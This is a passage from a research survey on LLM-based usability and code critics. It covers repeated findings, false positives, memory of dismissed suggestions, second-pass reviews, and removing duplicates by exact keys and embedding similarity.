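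A third study suggests that shared context isn't enough by itself to prevent repeats. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash review a prototype for monitoring children in intensive care. Each model received one prompt asking for all distinct violations, then 16 screenshots in order, one at a time, in the same conversation. Of GPT-4o's 100 findings, 30 were repeats, compared with 8 of Gemini's 76.

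| Study and model | How the model received the screens | Repeats among all findings | False positives after removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4, rental app | One task's screens together | 8 of 148 (5%) | 43 of 140 (31%) |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4, language app | One task's screens together | 9 of 148 (6%) | 52 of 139 (37%) |
| Guerino and colleagues, GPT-4o | Separate call for each screen | 43 of 111 (39%) | 27 of 68 (40%) |
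| Campos and colleagues, GPT-4o | One at a time in one conversation | 30 of 100 (30%) | 18 of 70 (26%) |
| Campos and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | One at a time in one conversation | 8 of 76 (11%) | 13 of 68 (19%) |

(The totals of 148 assume that the 8 and 9 duplicates were surplus findings. Campos and colleagues counted repeats only among true findings, so their false positives may include some repeats.)

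GPT-4o's rate of 30 percent is closer to its rate in separate calls than to GPT-4's rate with shared screens. Gemini had the same prompt and screenshots as GPT-4o and repeated itself about a third as often. Each model did only one run, so part of that gap may be chance. But a difference between models could easily be as large as the one people might attribute to context.

Gemini's list was shorter than GPT-4o's but contained slightly more real issues, 55 to 52, not counting repeats. The researchers' combined list had 127 issues, so recall was 43 percent for Gemini and 41 percent for GPT-4o. A good novelty instruction should also reduce repeats without losing issues, but here the reduction came from changing the model.

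Most of the repeats occurred because a model reported the same fault under several usability rules. GPT-4o also tended to repeat a fault when consecutive screenshots showed the same form, first empty and then filled in. The human inspectors avoided the more common kind of repeat by writing one entry for each fault and listing all the rules the fault broke. A prompt could ask a model to do the same. This instruction seems easier to follow than a general request for novelty because it specifies what to do when a fault fits two rules.

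A fixed output format can reduce repetition further. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had GPT-4o review the source code of 30 websites. With their early prompts, the output sometimes repeated the same heuristic dozens of times. They switched to a customized version of the model that returned one structured entry for each of the ten heuristics, and they report that its output consistently had the correct structure. They didn't count repeated issues, though, and a fault that violates two heuristics can still appear twice. The format could also hide real issues, because a site that violates one heuristic in several ways still gets only one entry for it.

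### Studies of newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the instruction that Zhong and colleagues proposed. Several 2026 studies gave newer models a whole flow to review, but they measured other things.

The closest study is *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to judge app designs made by AI agents. Each judge received every screen of a design in order, about nine on average, and had to inspect them all before scoring. The prompt allowed a judge to penalize one fault under two criteria only if the fault had two distinct effects. One of the 22 criteria was consistency across screens.

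The judges' scores matched professional designers' preferences between two designs for the same task 76.6 percent of the time. With a single overall score and no detailed criteria, agreement was 65.6 percent. The whole scoring scheme differed between these conditions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the rule against duplicate penalties. Current models can evidently use nine screens well enough to rank designs roughly as designers do. But a judge could rank designs correctly and still miss a mislabeled button, and Huang and colleagues do not report how many cross-screen issues their judges found.

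A model that sees the whole flow can still repeat findings if the work is split up in some other way. In *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models*, the model watched a complete screen recording but considered one usability rule per call, so the tool had to group duplicates afterwards by text similarity. The researchers preferred separate calls to a single call because the findings were more varied and detailed.

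*Usability Analysis of Configurator User Interfaces with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used a stricter format, in which the model gave one verdict on each of 18 criteria for 16 configurators, which are tools for customizing a product before buying it. The model answered "no issue" in 140 of the 288 cases. The quota in the prompt by Zhong and colleagues did not allow that answer. Reviewers found most of the reported issues plausible, a weaker standard than confirming that they were real.

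Other recent work has models explore a running interface. *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models try out web pages and each write a single report, which a coding agent used to repair the pages. The pages' average rating rose from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49, depending on which model had written the report. Repeated findings would barely affect this rating, since the agent needs to fix a fault only once even if the report mentions it twice. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) also has agents explore interfaces, searching whole apps for planted defects.

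The false positives of the GPT-4 era may not have disappeared. In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,765 single screenshots, using faults they had introduced into the code, such as text running off the edge. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.37 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.30, while a much smaller model built for the task scored 0.48. These faults are mostly small visual ones, so the scores aren't comparable with the results from 2025. But they show that a current general-purpose critic can still miss many faults on a single screen or report many that aren't there, even when it has no earlier findings to repeat.

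## A design tool that remembered dismissed suggestions

Duan and colleagues built a plugin for Figma, a program for drawing interface mockups, that kept a record of what designers thought of its earlier findings. The critics in the comparisons with human experts had no such record. The plugin used GPT-4 to check a mockup against written guidelines, such as Nielsen's ten rules. The designer could dismiss suggestions, edit the mockup and run the check again. Twelve designers tried it in an early user study of a critic with a memory. GPT-4 is an old model, but the study's main difficulties would arise with any model.

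### How the plugin remembered a dismissal

GPT-4 accepted only text at the time, so the plugin described each screen as structured data listing each element's type, label, position, size and color. One call to GPT-4 listed the guideline violations, and a second reworded them as advice. Each suggestion came with the guideline it was based on and an "X" that hid the suggestion and was meant to keep it from coming back.

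On the next run, the plugin built the prompt in this order:

1. General instructions and the guidelines.
2. The hidden suggestions, laid out as GPT-4's own earlier messages, with the data for the elements they concerned.
3. A message telling GPT-4 that these suggestions were wrong and asking it to reflect on why.
4. GPT-4's answer to that question.
5. The data for the current screen and the request for violations.

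The plugin copied the data for the old elements because the designer might have changed them since, in which case the current screen would no longer show what the suggestion was about.

All of this had to fit into a window of about 8,100 tokens. A screen took 3,000 to 5,000 tokens and the guidelines up to 2,000, so in the worst case about 1,100 were left for everything else, including GPT-4's answer. The plugin added suggestions the user had hidden only if there was room, so on a crowded screen, clicking the "X" may not have affected the next run. Duan and colleagues do not report how often this happened or how many suggestions the participants hid. Today's longer context windows have mostly removed this limit.

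A second weakness is that the prompt presented every hidden suggestion as wrong, although designers could also hide suggestions that were just unhelpful. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined why developers rejected comments from the AI code reviewer CodeRabbit. False positives were the most common cause but accounted for only 43.3 percent, and another 23.7 percent concerned intentional design trade-offs. If a designer hid a correct but trivial suggestion, GPT-4 had to make up an explanation of why it was wrong, which was then included in the next prompt. Letting designers record their reason for hiding a suggestion, as developers do when they answer a comment with "won't fix", would avoid this.

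The researchers wrote ordinary instructions against mistakes they could foresee, such as commenting on the phone's status bar. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which they also tried, often made those mistakes anyway.

### What the twelve designers saw

Each designer worked on three mobile mockups in a 90-minute session. They rated every suggestion for accuracy and helpfulness, edited the mockup to follow the helpful ones, then ran the plugin again and rated the new suggestions. Two mockups got two rounds of ratings and one got three. Designers could skip a change that needed too much work, such as restructuring a whole layout.

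| Rating | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 52% | 39% |
| Partially accurate | 28% | 26% |
| Not accurate | 20% | 35% |
| Helpful or very helpful | 47% | 33% |
| Moderately helpful | 19% | 16% |
| Slightly or not at all helpful | 34% | 51% |

Seven of the twelve said they would rather use the plugin for a single check than repeatedly, and three of those seven said the later feedback was less accurate and less helpful.

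Six participants complained of repeated feedback within a single round. In one mockup, GPT-4 suggested more space between the label "Name:" and the name beside it, then made the same suggestion for "Contact:" and "Location:". The designer could not dismiss the first suggestion before the other two appeared, so a memory that takes effect on the next run could not have helped. One participant proposed grouping such suggestions into one, as GitHub did with its code reviewer two years later.

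Another five participants had a problem that does involve the memory. GPT-4 often flagged icons without text labels, citing "Recognition over Recall", the guideline that users should not have to remember what things mean. When a designer dismissed the suggestion, GPT-4 sometimes repeated it in the next round but cited "Match Between System and Real World" instead. This is plainly a repeat to the designer, but a program that compared findings by element and guideline would count it as new.

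The prompt may have invited this. It asked for guideline violations and then told GPT-4 that a particular violation was wrong, and citing a different guideline is one way to correct a wrong violation. The switch also suggests that the dismissal had some effect. The researchers had set GPT-4 to give its most probable answer each time, so an unchanged icon would probably have drawn the same citation again, although edits elsewhere on the screen could have changed it too. A better record would state the decision without reference to a rule:

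> These icons do not need text labels. Do not suggest labels for them under any guideline.

Even this might not prevent repeats. The models that Campos and colleagues tested reported the same fault under several usability rules when nobody had dismissed any suggestions.

Five of the twelve designers saw a dismissed complaint return, but that figure doesn't give the memory's failure rate. Calculating the rate would require knowing how many dismissed complaints didn't return, and how many of those would not have returned even without the memory.

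### Why accuracy fell

Accuracy got worse as the memory filled up, but this doesn't establish that the memory was useless or harmful, because every designer used the version with the memory. Duan and colleagues compared other variants of their prompt on twelve mockups, but they did not try removing the dismissed suggestions. When they removed the guidelines, the helpful suggestions fell from 38 out of 63 to 14 out of 50.

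Precision should also fall in any such study, even if the critic gets no worse, because fixing real issues leaves fewer to find. Suppose a critic makes 6 true findings and 6 false ones about a mockup, none of them repeats. Its precision is 6/12, or 50 percent. The designer fixes 3 of the real issues and runs the critic again. If it reports the remaining 3 and again makes 6 false findings, its precision falls to 3/9, or 33 percent.

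The same arithmetic can reproduce the plugin's figures. Suppose the first round produced 100 suggestions, of which 52 were accurate, 28 partially accurate and 20 inaccurate. If edits reduced the first two groups to 22 and 15, and the number of inaccurate suggestions stayed at 20, the shares would be 39, 26 and 35 percent, matching the designers' ratings. The list would have to shrink by 43 percent, which is a large drop but seems possible, since the designers were told to act on the helpful suggestions. If the lists shrank by less, GPT-4 must have made more inaccurate suggestions in the later rounds than in the first.

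Duan and colleagues lean toward this second explanation, suggesting that the experts' edits left fewer violations to detect, which made the task harder and caused GPT-4 to report erroneous ones. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the number of false findings rose or whether they just made up more of a shorter list.

The size of the effect is easier to see with current critics whose error rates are known, such as the code reviewers that Farrag asked for an explanation and a fix. If 30 of 100 programs were faulty, these reviewers would reject about 30 faulty programs and 4 correct ones, so about 12 percent of their rejections would be wrong. If only 10 were faulty, the same models with the same prompt would reject about 10 faulty programs and 5 correct ones, and about 35 percent of their rejections would be wrong.

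The mockups probably still had many faults. When twelve other experts reviewed the original versions by hand, they and GPT-4 together found 100 distinct violations, of which GPT-4 had found only 38. The designers in the iterative study sometimes fixed things that GPT-4 had not mentioned, but many of the other 62 presumably remained. GPT-4 was running out of faults it could detect, so a round of poor suggestions doesn't mean that a design is nearly finished.

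The ratings could have fallen for other reasons too. In the first round the designers rated criticism of a stranger's mockup. Afterwards they rated criticism of one they had just revised, and they may have been less receptive to it. Complaints that returned under a new guideline would also have lowered the later scores. The ratings were also noisy. The three designers who saw each mockup agreed only slightly on the first round's suggestions (0.155 for accuracy and 0.085 for helpfulness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

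The study shows only that any benefit from the memory was too small to offset everything that was lowering accuracy at the same time.

### Showing a model what people rejected

Newer experiments outside design have compared prompts with and without a record of rejections, or with the record worded differently. In *Visible but Not Avoided*, Chen, Chen and Vong (2026) had three open models with roughly 24 to 32 billion parameters improve an AI agent that operates phone apps. At each of 30 steps, a model chose one of 40 named edits to the agent's setup, and the software kept the edit only if it raised the agent's accuracy enough. The prompt showed earlier attempts and their results. Because every edit had a name, the researchers could count repeats exactly, which is much harder with design criticism.

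The researchers first tested the models with rejected edits that the models mostly had not chosen themselves. Two models never picked a rejected edit, and the third rarely did. In their own runs, however, all three returned to edits they had already seen rejected, at a rate 32 percentage points higher on average. Between 28 and 63 percent of their valid choices led to a combination the software had already evaluated. This seems to happen because the rejected edits in a real run are the ones the model itself prefers. The models still preferred them when the researchers deleted the history.

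The same should hold for critics, since a dismissed finding is one the critic already tended to produce. A test of a record of dismissals should therefore use the critic's own rejected findings, because invented ones would probably make the record look more effective than it is.

The wording of the record also mattered. A sentence saying that the listed edits were already in use or had been tried and rejected lowered repeats by 16 percentage points compared with a neutral list of the same edits. Adding "Do not propose any of them" lowered repeats by about 5 more points, though this could be chance. Without such a sentence, the ordinary history reduced repeats for two models and increased them for the third.

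A record can backfire more badly in very small models. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, just after they had made a faulty call to a software tool. When the failed call and its error message stayed in the transcript, the probability of making the same call again, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from seeing the exact text of the call, whether or not the transcript said it had failed. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of the failure removed 76 percent of the effect. Deleting the failure entirely made exact repeats even more common, because the model then faced the same prompt that had produced the mistake.

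The plugin quoted the rejected suggestion as the model's own earlier message, an arrangement that Gumaan found harmful. GPT-4 was much larger than the models Gumaan tested, so the harm may have been slight or absent. Still, describing a rejected complaint in a short note instead of quoting it takes little effort. Larger systems may also have trouble setting aside what a user has rejected. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that merely mentioning a change that the user then turned down could derail a model's later work on code, databases and mathematics.

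In *make llms shut up*, adapted from a December 2024 talk, Daksh describes early attempts to quiet the code reviewer sold by his company, Greptile. By the company's own analysis, about 19 percent of the reviewer's comments were good, 2 percent were incorrect and 79 percent were true but too minor for the developer to care about. The team tried putting examples of good and bad comments in the prompt, but this made the reviewer worse, apparently because it picked up on superficial features of the examples. Daksh gives no figures for that attempt. The team abandoned the approach and got better results by comparing finished comments with downvoted ones outside the prompt. The plugin's label, "inaccurate", would have been false of nearly every comment that Greptile's analysis found developers didn't want.

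Examples can also help a critic. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (2024) describes a later project in which Duan and others collected design critiques written by people. Including a few of them in the prompt significantly improved a model's feedback, though not to the level of human experts. These examples showed the model what a good critique looks like, while the plugin's showed only what to avoid.

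### A comparison that is still missing

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test comparing a design critic with and without a memory of dismissed suggestions. The closest recent work is *CritiqueCrew* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested a Figma tool in two studies with 24 professional designers each. Designers could question the tool's suggestions in a conversation. The first study compared it with an existing plugin that gives a fixed list of issues, and the second compared separate expert roles with a single general expert. The new tool did better in both, but neither study varied what it remembered.

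Their materials would suit the missing test well. Each mockup had four or five screens and about 16 issues that the researchers had planted. One could run a critic on a mockup, collect designers' dismissals, make one fixed set of edits, and run the critic again with and without the dismissals in its prompt. The same issues would remain in both runs, which removes the problem with falling precision. Counting the complaints that came back under any guideline would measure the benefit. The planted issues would show whether the dismissals also made the critic miss real problems, for example if dismissing a request to label a familiar shopping-bag icon made it ignore an icon that users couldn't understand.

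## Controlled experiments on second and later passes

A second review of the same work can find more issues for three reasons. A model's output varies between runs, so another run may catch something the last one missed. A different model may notice faults that the original one tends to overlook. A critic that can see the earlier findings may look elsewhere. A running issue list can work only through this third effect, which experimenters have studied least.

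### One review against two

The closest experiment is Song's *More Rounds, More Noise*. It used 30 pieces of work in Korean (ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece once or twice, and the second review always took place in a new session.

Song tried three kinds of second review. In one, the second reviewer received only the work. In another, it also received follow-up questions written by the first reviewer. In the third, it received the work, the questions, and answers from a separate session that played the author.

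None of the second reviewers received the first reviewer's findings. A reviewer might infer a finding from a question, such as one about what happens when a file is empty, but couldn't tell from the question that anyone had reported an issue. The prompt that included the answers also had a kind of novelty instruction, to "focus on finding new errors in the artifact itself", but it didn't list the old errors. The experiment therefore tests repeated review with some indirect memory, which is only analogous to review with a running issue list.

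| What the second reviewer saw besides the work | New true findings per piece | Added false positives per piece | Precision (repeats count as errors) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | – | – | 29.7% | 52.9% |
| Questions (2a) | 0.34 | 3.94 | 19.7% | 59.1% |
| Questions and answers (2b) | 0.37 | 3.24 | 20.4% | 60.7% |
| Nothing (2c) | 0.43 | 4.47 | 16.8% | 62.0% |

(Added false positives are the average total from both reviews minus the 5.23 from a single review.)

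Song reports 4 to 5 new false positives per new true finding in one passage and about 9 in another. The ratios calculated from the table are 11.6 with questions, 8.8 with questions and answers, and 10.4 with nothing. The figure of 9 is therefore right for questions and answers, but 4 to 5 is too low for every design. A single review produced about 2 false positives per distinct true finding.

Song's explanation, the pressure to find something new, doesn't apply to the second reviewers who saw only the work. Their results look like a repeat of the first review. One review produced 9.3 findings per piece and two together produced 18.4, while false positives rose from 5.2 to 9.7. The second reviewer was about as accurate as the first, but most of its true findings were repeats.

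The scoring also exaggerates the loss of precision, because a repeat of a true finding counts as an error. Song's averages allow two other calculations:

| What the second reviewer saw besides the work | Repeats of true findings per piece | Precision, repeats count as errors | Precision, repeats removed | Precision, repeats count as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second review | 1.43 | 30% | 34% | 44% |
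| Questions | 3.27 | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Questions and answers | 3.70 | 20% | 26% | 44% |
| Nothing | 5.60 | 17% | 24% | 47% |

Once repeats are removed from the merged lists, a second review lowers precision by 7 to 9 points, a smaller drop than the one reported. The true drop may be smaller still, because Song did not merge false positives that made the same false claim.

The same averages give a rough estimate of the indirect memory's effect. Second reviewers who saw only the work added about 4.2 repeats of true findings per piece. Those who also saw the questions added 1.8, and those who saw both the questions and the answers added 2.3. Repeats therefore fell by about half in both groups. Added false positives fell by 12 percent with the questions alone and 28 percent with the answers too, while new true findings fell by 21 and 14 percent, respectively. This is some evidence that memory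 mostly removes repeats.

The evidence is also thin, because Song ran the design without questions only once per piece. Its average of 0.43 new true findings per piece comes from about 13 errors in 9 of the 30 pieces, so the apparent loss of true findings could easily be chance. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the questions from the effect of asking for new errors.

In a ten-piece pilot, adding a third round raised recall from 52 to 54 percent but lowered precision from 18 to 14 percent, with repeats again counted as errors. Some second reviewers had criticized the author's answers, but telling them not to reduced false positives only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. One remedy Song suggests, but did not test, is replacing the raw conversation with a structured summary of earlier findings, which would be a running issue list.

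All these numbers depend heavily on the program that matches findings to planted errors. Single reviews of the same 30 pieces by the same model had a recall of 53 percent here and 27 percent in Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?*, largely because the matching programs differed.

Some of the false positives may also be real issues that nobody planted. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of the benchmark's labels. *GUITAR-Bench* checked 20 unmatched reports from Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5.5, and found that 11 described real defects. If second reviewers tend to find unplanted faults once they have run out of easy planted ones, the true exchange rate is better than 10 to 1.

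### More samples from one model

*GUITAR-Bench*, in which AI agents search web apps for 95 planted defects, shows how recall grows over four independent runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 21.1 percent of the defects in one run on average, 29.3 percent in two, 33.7 percent in three and 35.8 percent in four. GLM-5.3-Flash found 24.7, 34.9, 40.8 and 45.3 percent. Each additional run raised recall, but by less than the one before.

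If every defect had the same 21.1 percent chance of turning up in each DeepSeek run, four runs would have found 61 percent. The actual figure is much lower because the runs kept finding the same defects. Some defects are easy for a given model to find and others are nearly invisible to it, and running the model again rarely helps it find the second kind. The researchers don't report precision for the combined runs. In single runs, only 10 percent of DeepSeek's reports and 6 percent of GLM's matched a planted defect.

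Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how repeated readings affect both fault detection and false alarms. GPT-5.6 Terra read 110 faulty programs and 150 correct ones eight times each, with no memory between readings. The faults were hard to spot, since every program had passed the tests visible to the critic. A single reading flagged 10.7 percent of the faulty programs on average. Over all eight readings, the model flagged 33 of the 110 faulty programs (30 percent) and 24 of the 150 correct ones (16 percent) at least once. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points of recall.

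Dong also pooled 20 readings from three groups of models. Together, the readings flagged 53 faulty programs and 54 correct ones. The extra readings added 20 of those faulty programs and 30 of the correct ones. Dong counts flagged programs rather than individual findings, so repeated findings don't affect these results.

More readings help only if the output varies. Dong ran another model at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable output nearly every time. The model's verdict varied between readings for only 3 of the 110 faulty programs, and the eighth reading added 0.2 points of recall.

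False findings seem to vary more than true ones, which makes each additional run a worse bargain. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned JavaScript code for security holes five times. Of the distinct findings that matched a reference list, 85 percent appeared in all five runs, compared with 14 percent of the unmatched ones. Half of the unmatched findings (80 of 161) appeared in only one run. Across all the models, then, a typical run contributed 16 unmatched findings that the other four lacked, but at most 5 matched ones. (The reference list comes from Snyk's own scanner, so some unmatched findings may be real.)

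Paina and colleagues describe a similar pattern in bug searches, with a stable core of findings that keep returning and an apparently endless supply of rare ones. A running issue list should work well for the core findings, which the critic would otherwise report in nearly every pass. But each rare false positive is new when it appears, so neither the list nor an instruction to report only new issues gives the critic a reason to leave it out.

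Agreement between independent reviews can also be used to filter findings. When Song kept only the findings that appeared in at least two of three independent reviews, F1 rose slightly, from 0.376 for a single review to 0.393.

### A different model or a better one

*When Does a Second Model Help?* reused the 30 pieces of work with their 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 64 errors. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85.

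Much of this gain may have come from using a better critic rather than from mixing models. A single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together, so it is fairer to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where no review had failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a gap of 4 percentage points that could be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −2 to 10).

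The totals also depended on which runs were combined. Three Opus runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Pairs of Opus reviews found 45 to 64 errors and mixed pairs found 67 to 85; the headline figures are the highest in each range. The mixed pairs consistently found more, and their findings overlapped by 37 to 46 percent on the Jaccard index, compared with 52 to 62 percent for two runs of one model. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 85 to 87.

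Those models are now several releases old, but newer results also favor a better critic over more passes. In an exploratory comparison by Dong, four readings by GPT-6 Astra caught 11.5 percentage points more of the faulty programs than four by GPT-5.6 Terra, with almost the same false-alarm rate. In *GUITAR-Bench*, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 69 of the 95 defects in one run. Six models using a simpler setup, including Opus 5.5, found only 53 combined, so the software around a model can evidently matter as much as the model.

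Someone who adds an issue list while also switching to a newer critic can't attribute the improvement to the list.

### Sight of earlier findings

In one experiment, the critic could see its earlier findings. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 pieces in the conversations in which it had written them. It reviewed each piece either once or twice, with the first review still in context during the second. The prompt for the second review asked it to check everything again, "focusing especially on parts you did not point out before". This is a mild instruction to look for new issues, although Song kept no record of the exact prompts the sessions received.

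The second review had lower precision than a single review (21.0 percent versus 26.2 percent) and lower recall (22.7 percent versus 28.3 percent). Song does not count repeats separately here. In the run that Song tested, the difference in F1 could be due to chance.

These are probably figures for the second review alone. A single review produced 5.6 findings per piece, so two reviews together would normally produce more than the 5.5 reported here. If the figures cover only the second review, the lower recall is ambiguous. The critic may have followed the instruction and left out true findings it had already reported, in which case the reader lost nothing, or it may simply have done a worse job. Song did not track individual errors from one review to the next, so the results can't distinguish these explanations.

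*When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that a single self-review and a repeated one together found 53 of the 150 errors, within the range of 45 to 64 for pairs of fresh reviews. Seeing the earlier findings thus had no obvious effect on coverage. But the two self-reviews may come from separate sessions, in which case the repeated one was responding to a different first review. The fresh reviewers also lacked the conversation in which the model had written the work, and many of them answered in English instead of Korean.

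Dong tested a rule similar to a novelty instruction. The critic could see the tests that each program had already passed, and Dong told the critic to find what those tests did not cover. Like earlier findings, passed tests show a critic what someone has already covered. With the rule, the critic flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs in a single reading, compared with 10 without it. It also flagged about 7 more of 56 correct programs, though this increase could be due to chance. In a larger comparison, the rule raised recall by 31 percentage points and the false-alarm rate on correct code by 21 points.

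*SWE-sweep* (2026) compares ten sequential attempts with ten independent attempts at finding and fixing bugs in five code repositories. With high reasoning effort, the model Luna fixed 3.5 percent of the bugs in sequence and 4.1 percent independently. With default effort, it fixed 0.9 percent in sequence and 0.6 percent independently. These results give no reason to expect either arrangement to always do better. The percentages are also small, and later agents in a sequence may inherit repaired code as well as information about earlier work, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of that information.

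A second pass can also damage the first one's results if it has to rewrite them. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 replace patient identifiers in 100 clinical notes with placeholders, then search its own output for any it had missed. The number of false positives varied from 532 to 1,524 over three runs. The model had reformatted the notes while rewriting them, and the scoring program counted many of the changes as false redactions. When the second pass instead returned its additions in a structured format, this instability disappeared, but the pass added only 20 redactions. This supports having the critic return only its additions and letting ordinary software maintain the list of findings.

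### The missing experiment

A direct test of a running issue list would use the same critic on the same work for the same number of passes, with and without the list. It could go like this:

1. The critic reviews a piece of work once, and the software saves the findings.
2. In the independent condition, the critic reviews the work again with the original prompt and no access to those findings.
3. In the informed condition, the critic reviews the work again with the findings in a running issue list, an instruction to report only new issues, and permission to report none.
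4. Both conditions continue for the same number of passes, and the informed condition updates its list each time.
5. The researchers merge the findings within each condition and count the distinct issues.

Both conditions should start from the same saved review. If each had its own first review, ordinary variation between reviews could hide the effect of the list. The Opus runs, for example, found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

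The work must also stay unchanged between passes. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), a study of coding agents, many re-review prompts contained summaries of earlier findings. In 6 of 30 re-reviews that followed a report with no blocking findings, the reviewer reported at least one. Because the work had changed in between, the researchers couldn't tell whether the earlier review had missed these faults or the revisions had introduced them.

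The main outcome should be the number of distinct real issues found by the end. Distinct false positives, repeats of true findings and repeats of false ones should be counted separately, because a single precision figure would combine them. Findings that don't match the answer key should be checked by people who don't know which condition produced them. In the study by Palacios and colleagues, experts examined 49 supposed false positives and found that all of them were real identifiers missing from the answer key.

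Two more conditions, one with only the novelty instruction and one with only the list of earlier findings, would show which part of the prompt matters. The planted faults should include some that are closely related, such as two separate faults in one progress bar, to test whether the critic mistakes a new issue for a listed one. Adding a few false findings to the starting list would show whether the critic challenges or copies them in later passes.

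The experiment would have to be larger than Song's. Its second reviews found about 0.4 new true issues per piece. If such findings follow a Poisson distribution, an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of one quarter requires more than 500 second reviews in each condition, and Song had at most 90. Using pieces with more faults would reduce the number needed. Additional passes would show whether the informed critic eventually stops finding anything, as people running long bug searches would hope.

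Counting distinct issues after merging also makes the test of the list fair. To be justified, the list would have to help the critic find more real issues, report fewer false positives, or find the same issues with less computing and human checking. Fewer repeats in the raw output would not be enough, because software or a person can remove repeats from the independent reviews afterwards.

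## Removing repeats after the review

A team can let a critic report freely and remove repeats from the list afterwards, instead of asking it not to repeat itself. The critic then needs no memory of earlier findings, so each review can be independent.

Cleanup after the review can merge findings or filter them. Merging combines findings that describe the same thing, and the reader loses nothing if they are grouped correctly. Filtering drops findings that seem false or unimportant, so it can lose real issues. Many tools do both in one step, which makes it hard to tell how much of an improvement came from removing repeats.

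### Exact keys

The simplest way to merge findings is to build a key from a few fields, such as file, line and category, and keep one finding per key. Quorum's *Deduping reviewer findings without losing signal* (2026) describes a small vendor's tool that runs three AI reviewers on the same code. The tool merges findings with the same file, line and title, ignoring capitalization, and keeps the most severe one.

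This key can leave many repeats. "Missing null check" and "No check for null" on the same line have different titles, so both remain. Using a category instead of the title would merge them, but it would also merge two separate missing checks on that line. Line numbers also change between reviews, such as when the author adds a line near the top of the file.

Repeats are harder to remove from interface reviews. If the key combined the screen, the element and the guideline, a single complaint about the progress bar in the sign-up flow would get five keys, one for each screen. A dismissed complaint that returned under a new guideline, as in the study by Duan and colleagues, would also get a new key. If the key contained only the element, two separate faults in the progress bar, the missing step numbers and the unwanted reset, would be merged.

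Quorum nevertheless prefers its exact key to the alternatives. Its team found that embeddings cost more, removed fewer repeats and occasionally merged two different findings. The company gives no figures, so this is only one team's experience.

### Embeddings and the similarity threshold

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

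cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ². The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A program merges two findings if their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a critic makes these three findings about a sign-up screen:

- A: "The grey text on the Next button has too little contrast."
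- B: "The label on the Next button is hard to read against its background."
- C: "The grey hint in the email field has too little contrast."

A and B are the same issue, while C needs its own fix. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose each embedding here has three: (2, 1, 0) for A, (1, 3, 0) for B and (2, 0, 1) for C. The cosine similarity of A and C is then 4/(√5 × √5), or 0.80, and for A and B it is 5/(√5 × √10), or 0.71.

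| Pair | Same issue? | Similarity | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.71 | Merged | Separate (wrong) | Separate (wrong) |
| A and C | No | 0.80 | Merged (wrong) | Merged (wrong) | Separate |
| B and C | No | 0.28 | Joined through A (wrong) | Separate | Separate |

No threshold works here, because the two separate issues share more wording than the two descriptions of one issue. The loose threshold hides the fault in the email field, the strict one leaves a repeat, and the middle one does both. The numbers are invented, but real findings about contrast also tend to use the same words.

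*Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* used a threshold of 0.7 with a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The researchers call 0.7 a "feasible value" in their experiments and report no comparison with other thresholds. After the grouping, Gemini 2.0 Flash (now an old model) summarized each group and ranked the results by severity.

Ninety-five people with a background in software engineering then each rated the three top-ranked findings for one recorded task, which gave 285 sets of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, the issues averaged 4.21 for clarity and 4.04 for plausibility. Participants would not have noticed the issue without help in 33 percent of cases and would have in 48 percent.

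These ratings are weak evidence of how well the merging worked. Nobody saw an unmerged list, and someone who reads three findings can't tell whether repeats remain further down or whether a separate issue was wrongly merged into another. The summaries may have lost the main points of issues grouped by mistake, since the prompt asked for one statement of "the main user pain point" and told the model to avoid repeating examples. Some participants found the recommendations too general, and one wanted to know which of several input fields had the problem. Merging may have removed such details, though the original findings could have been just as vague.

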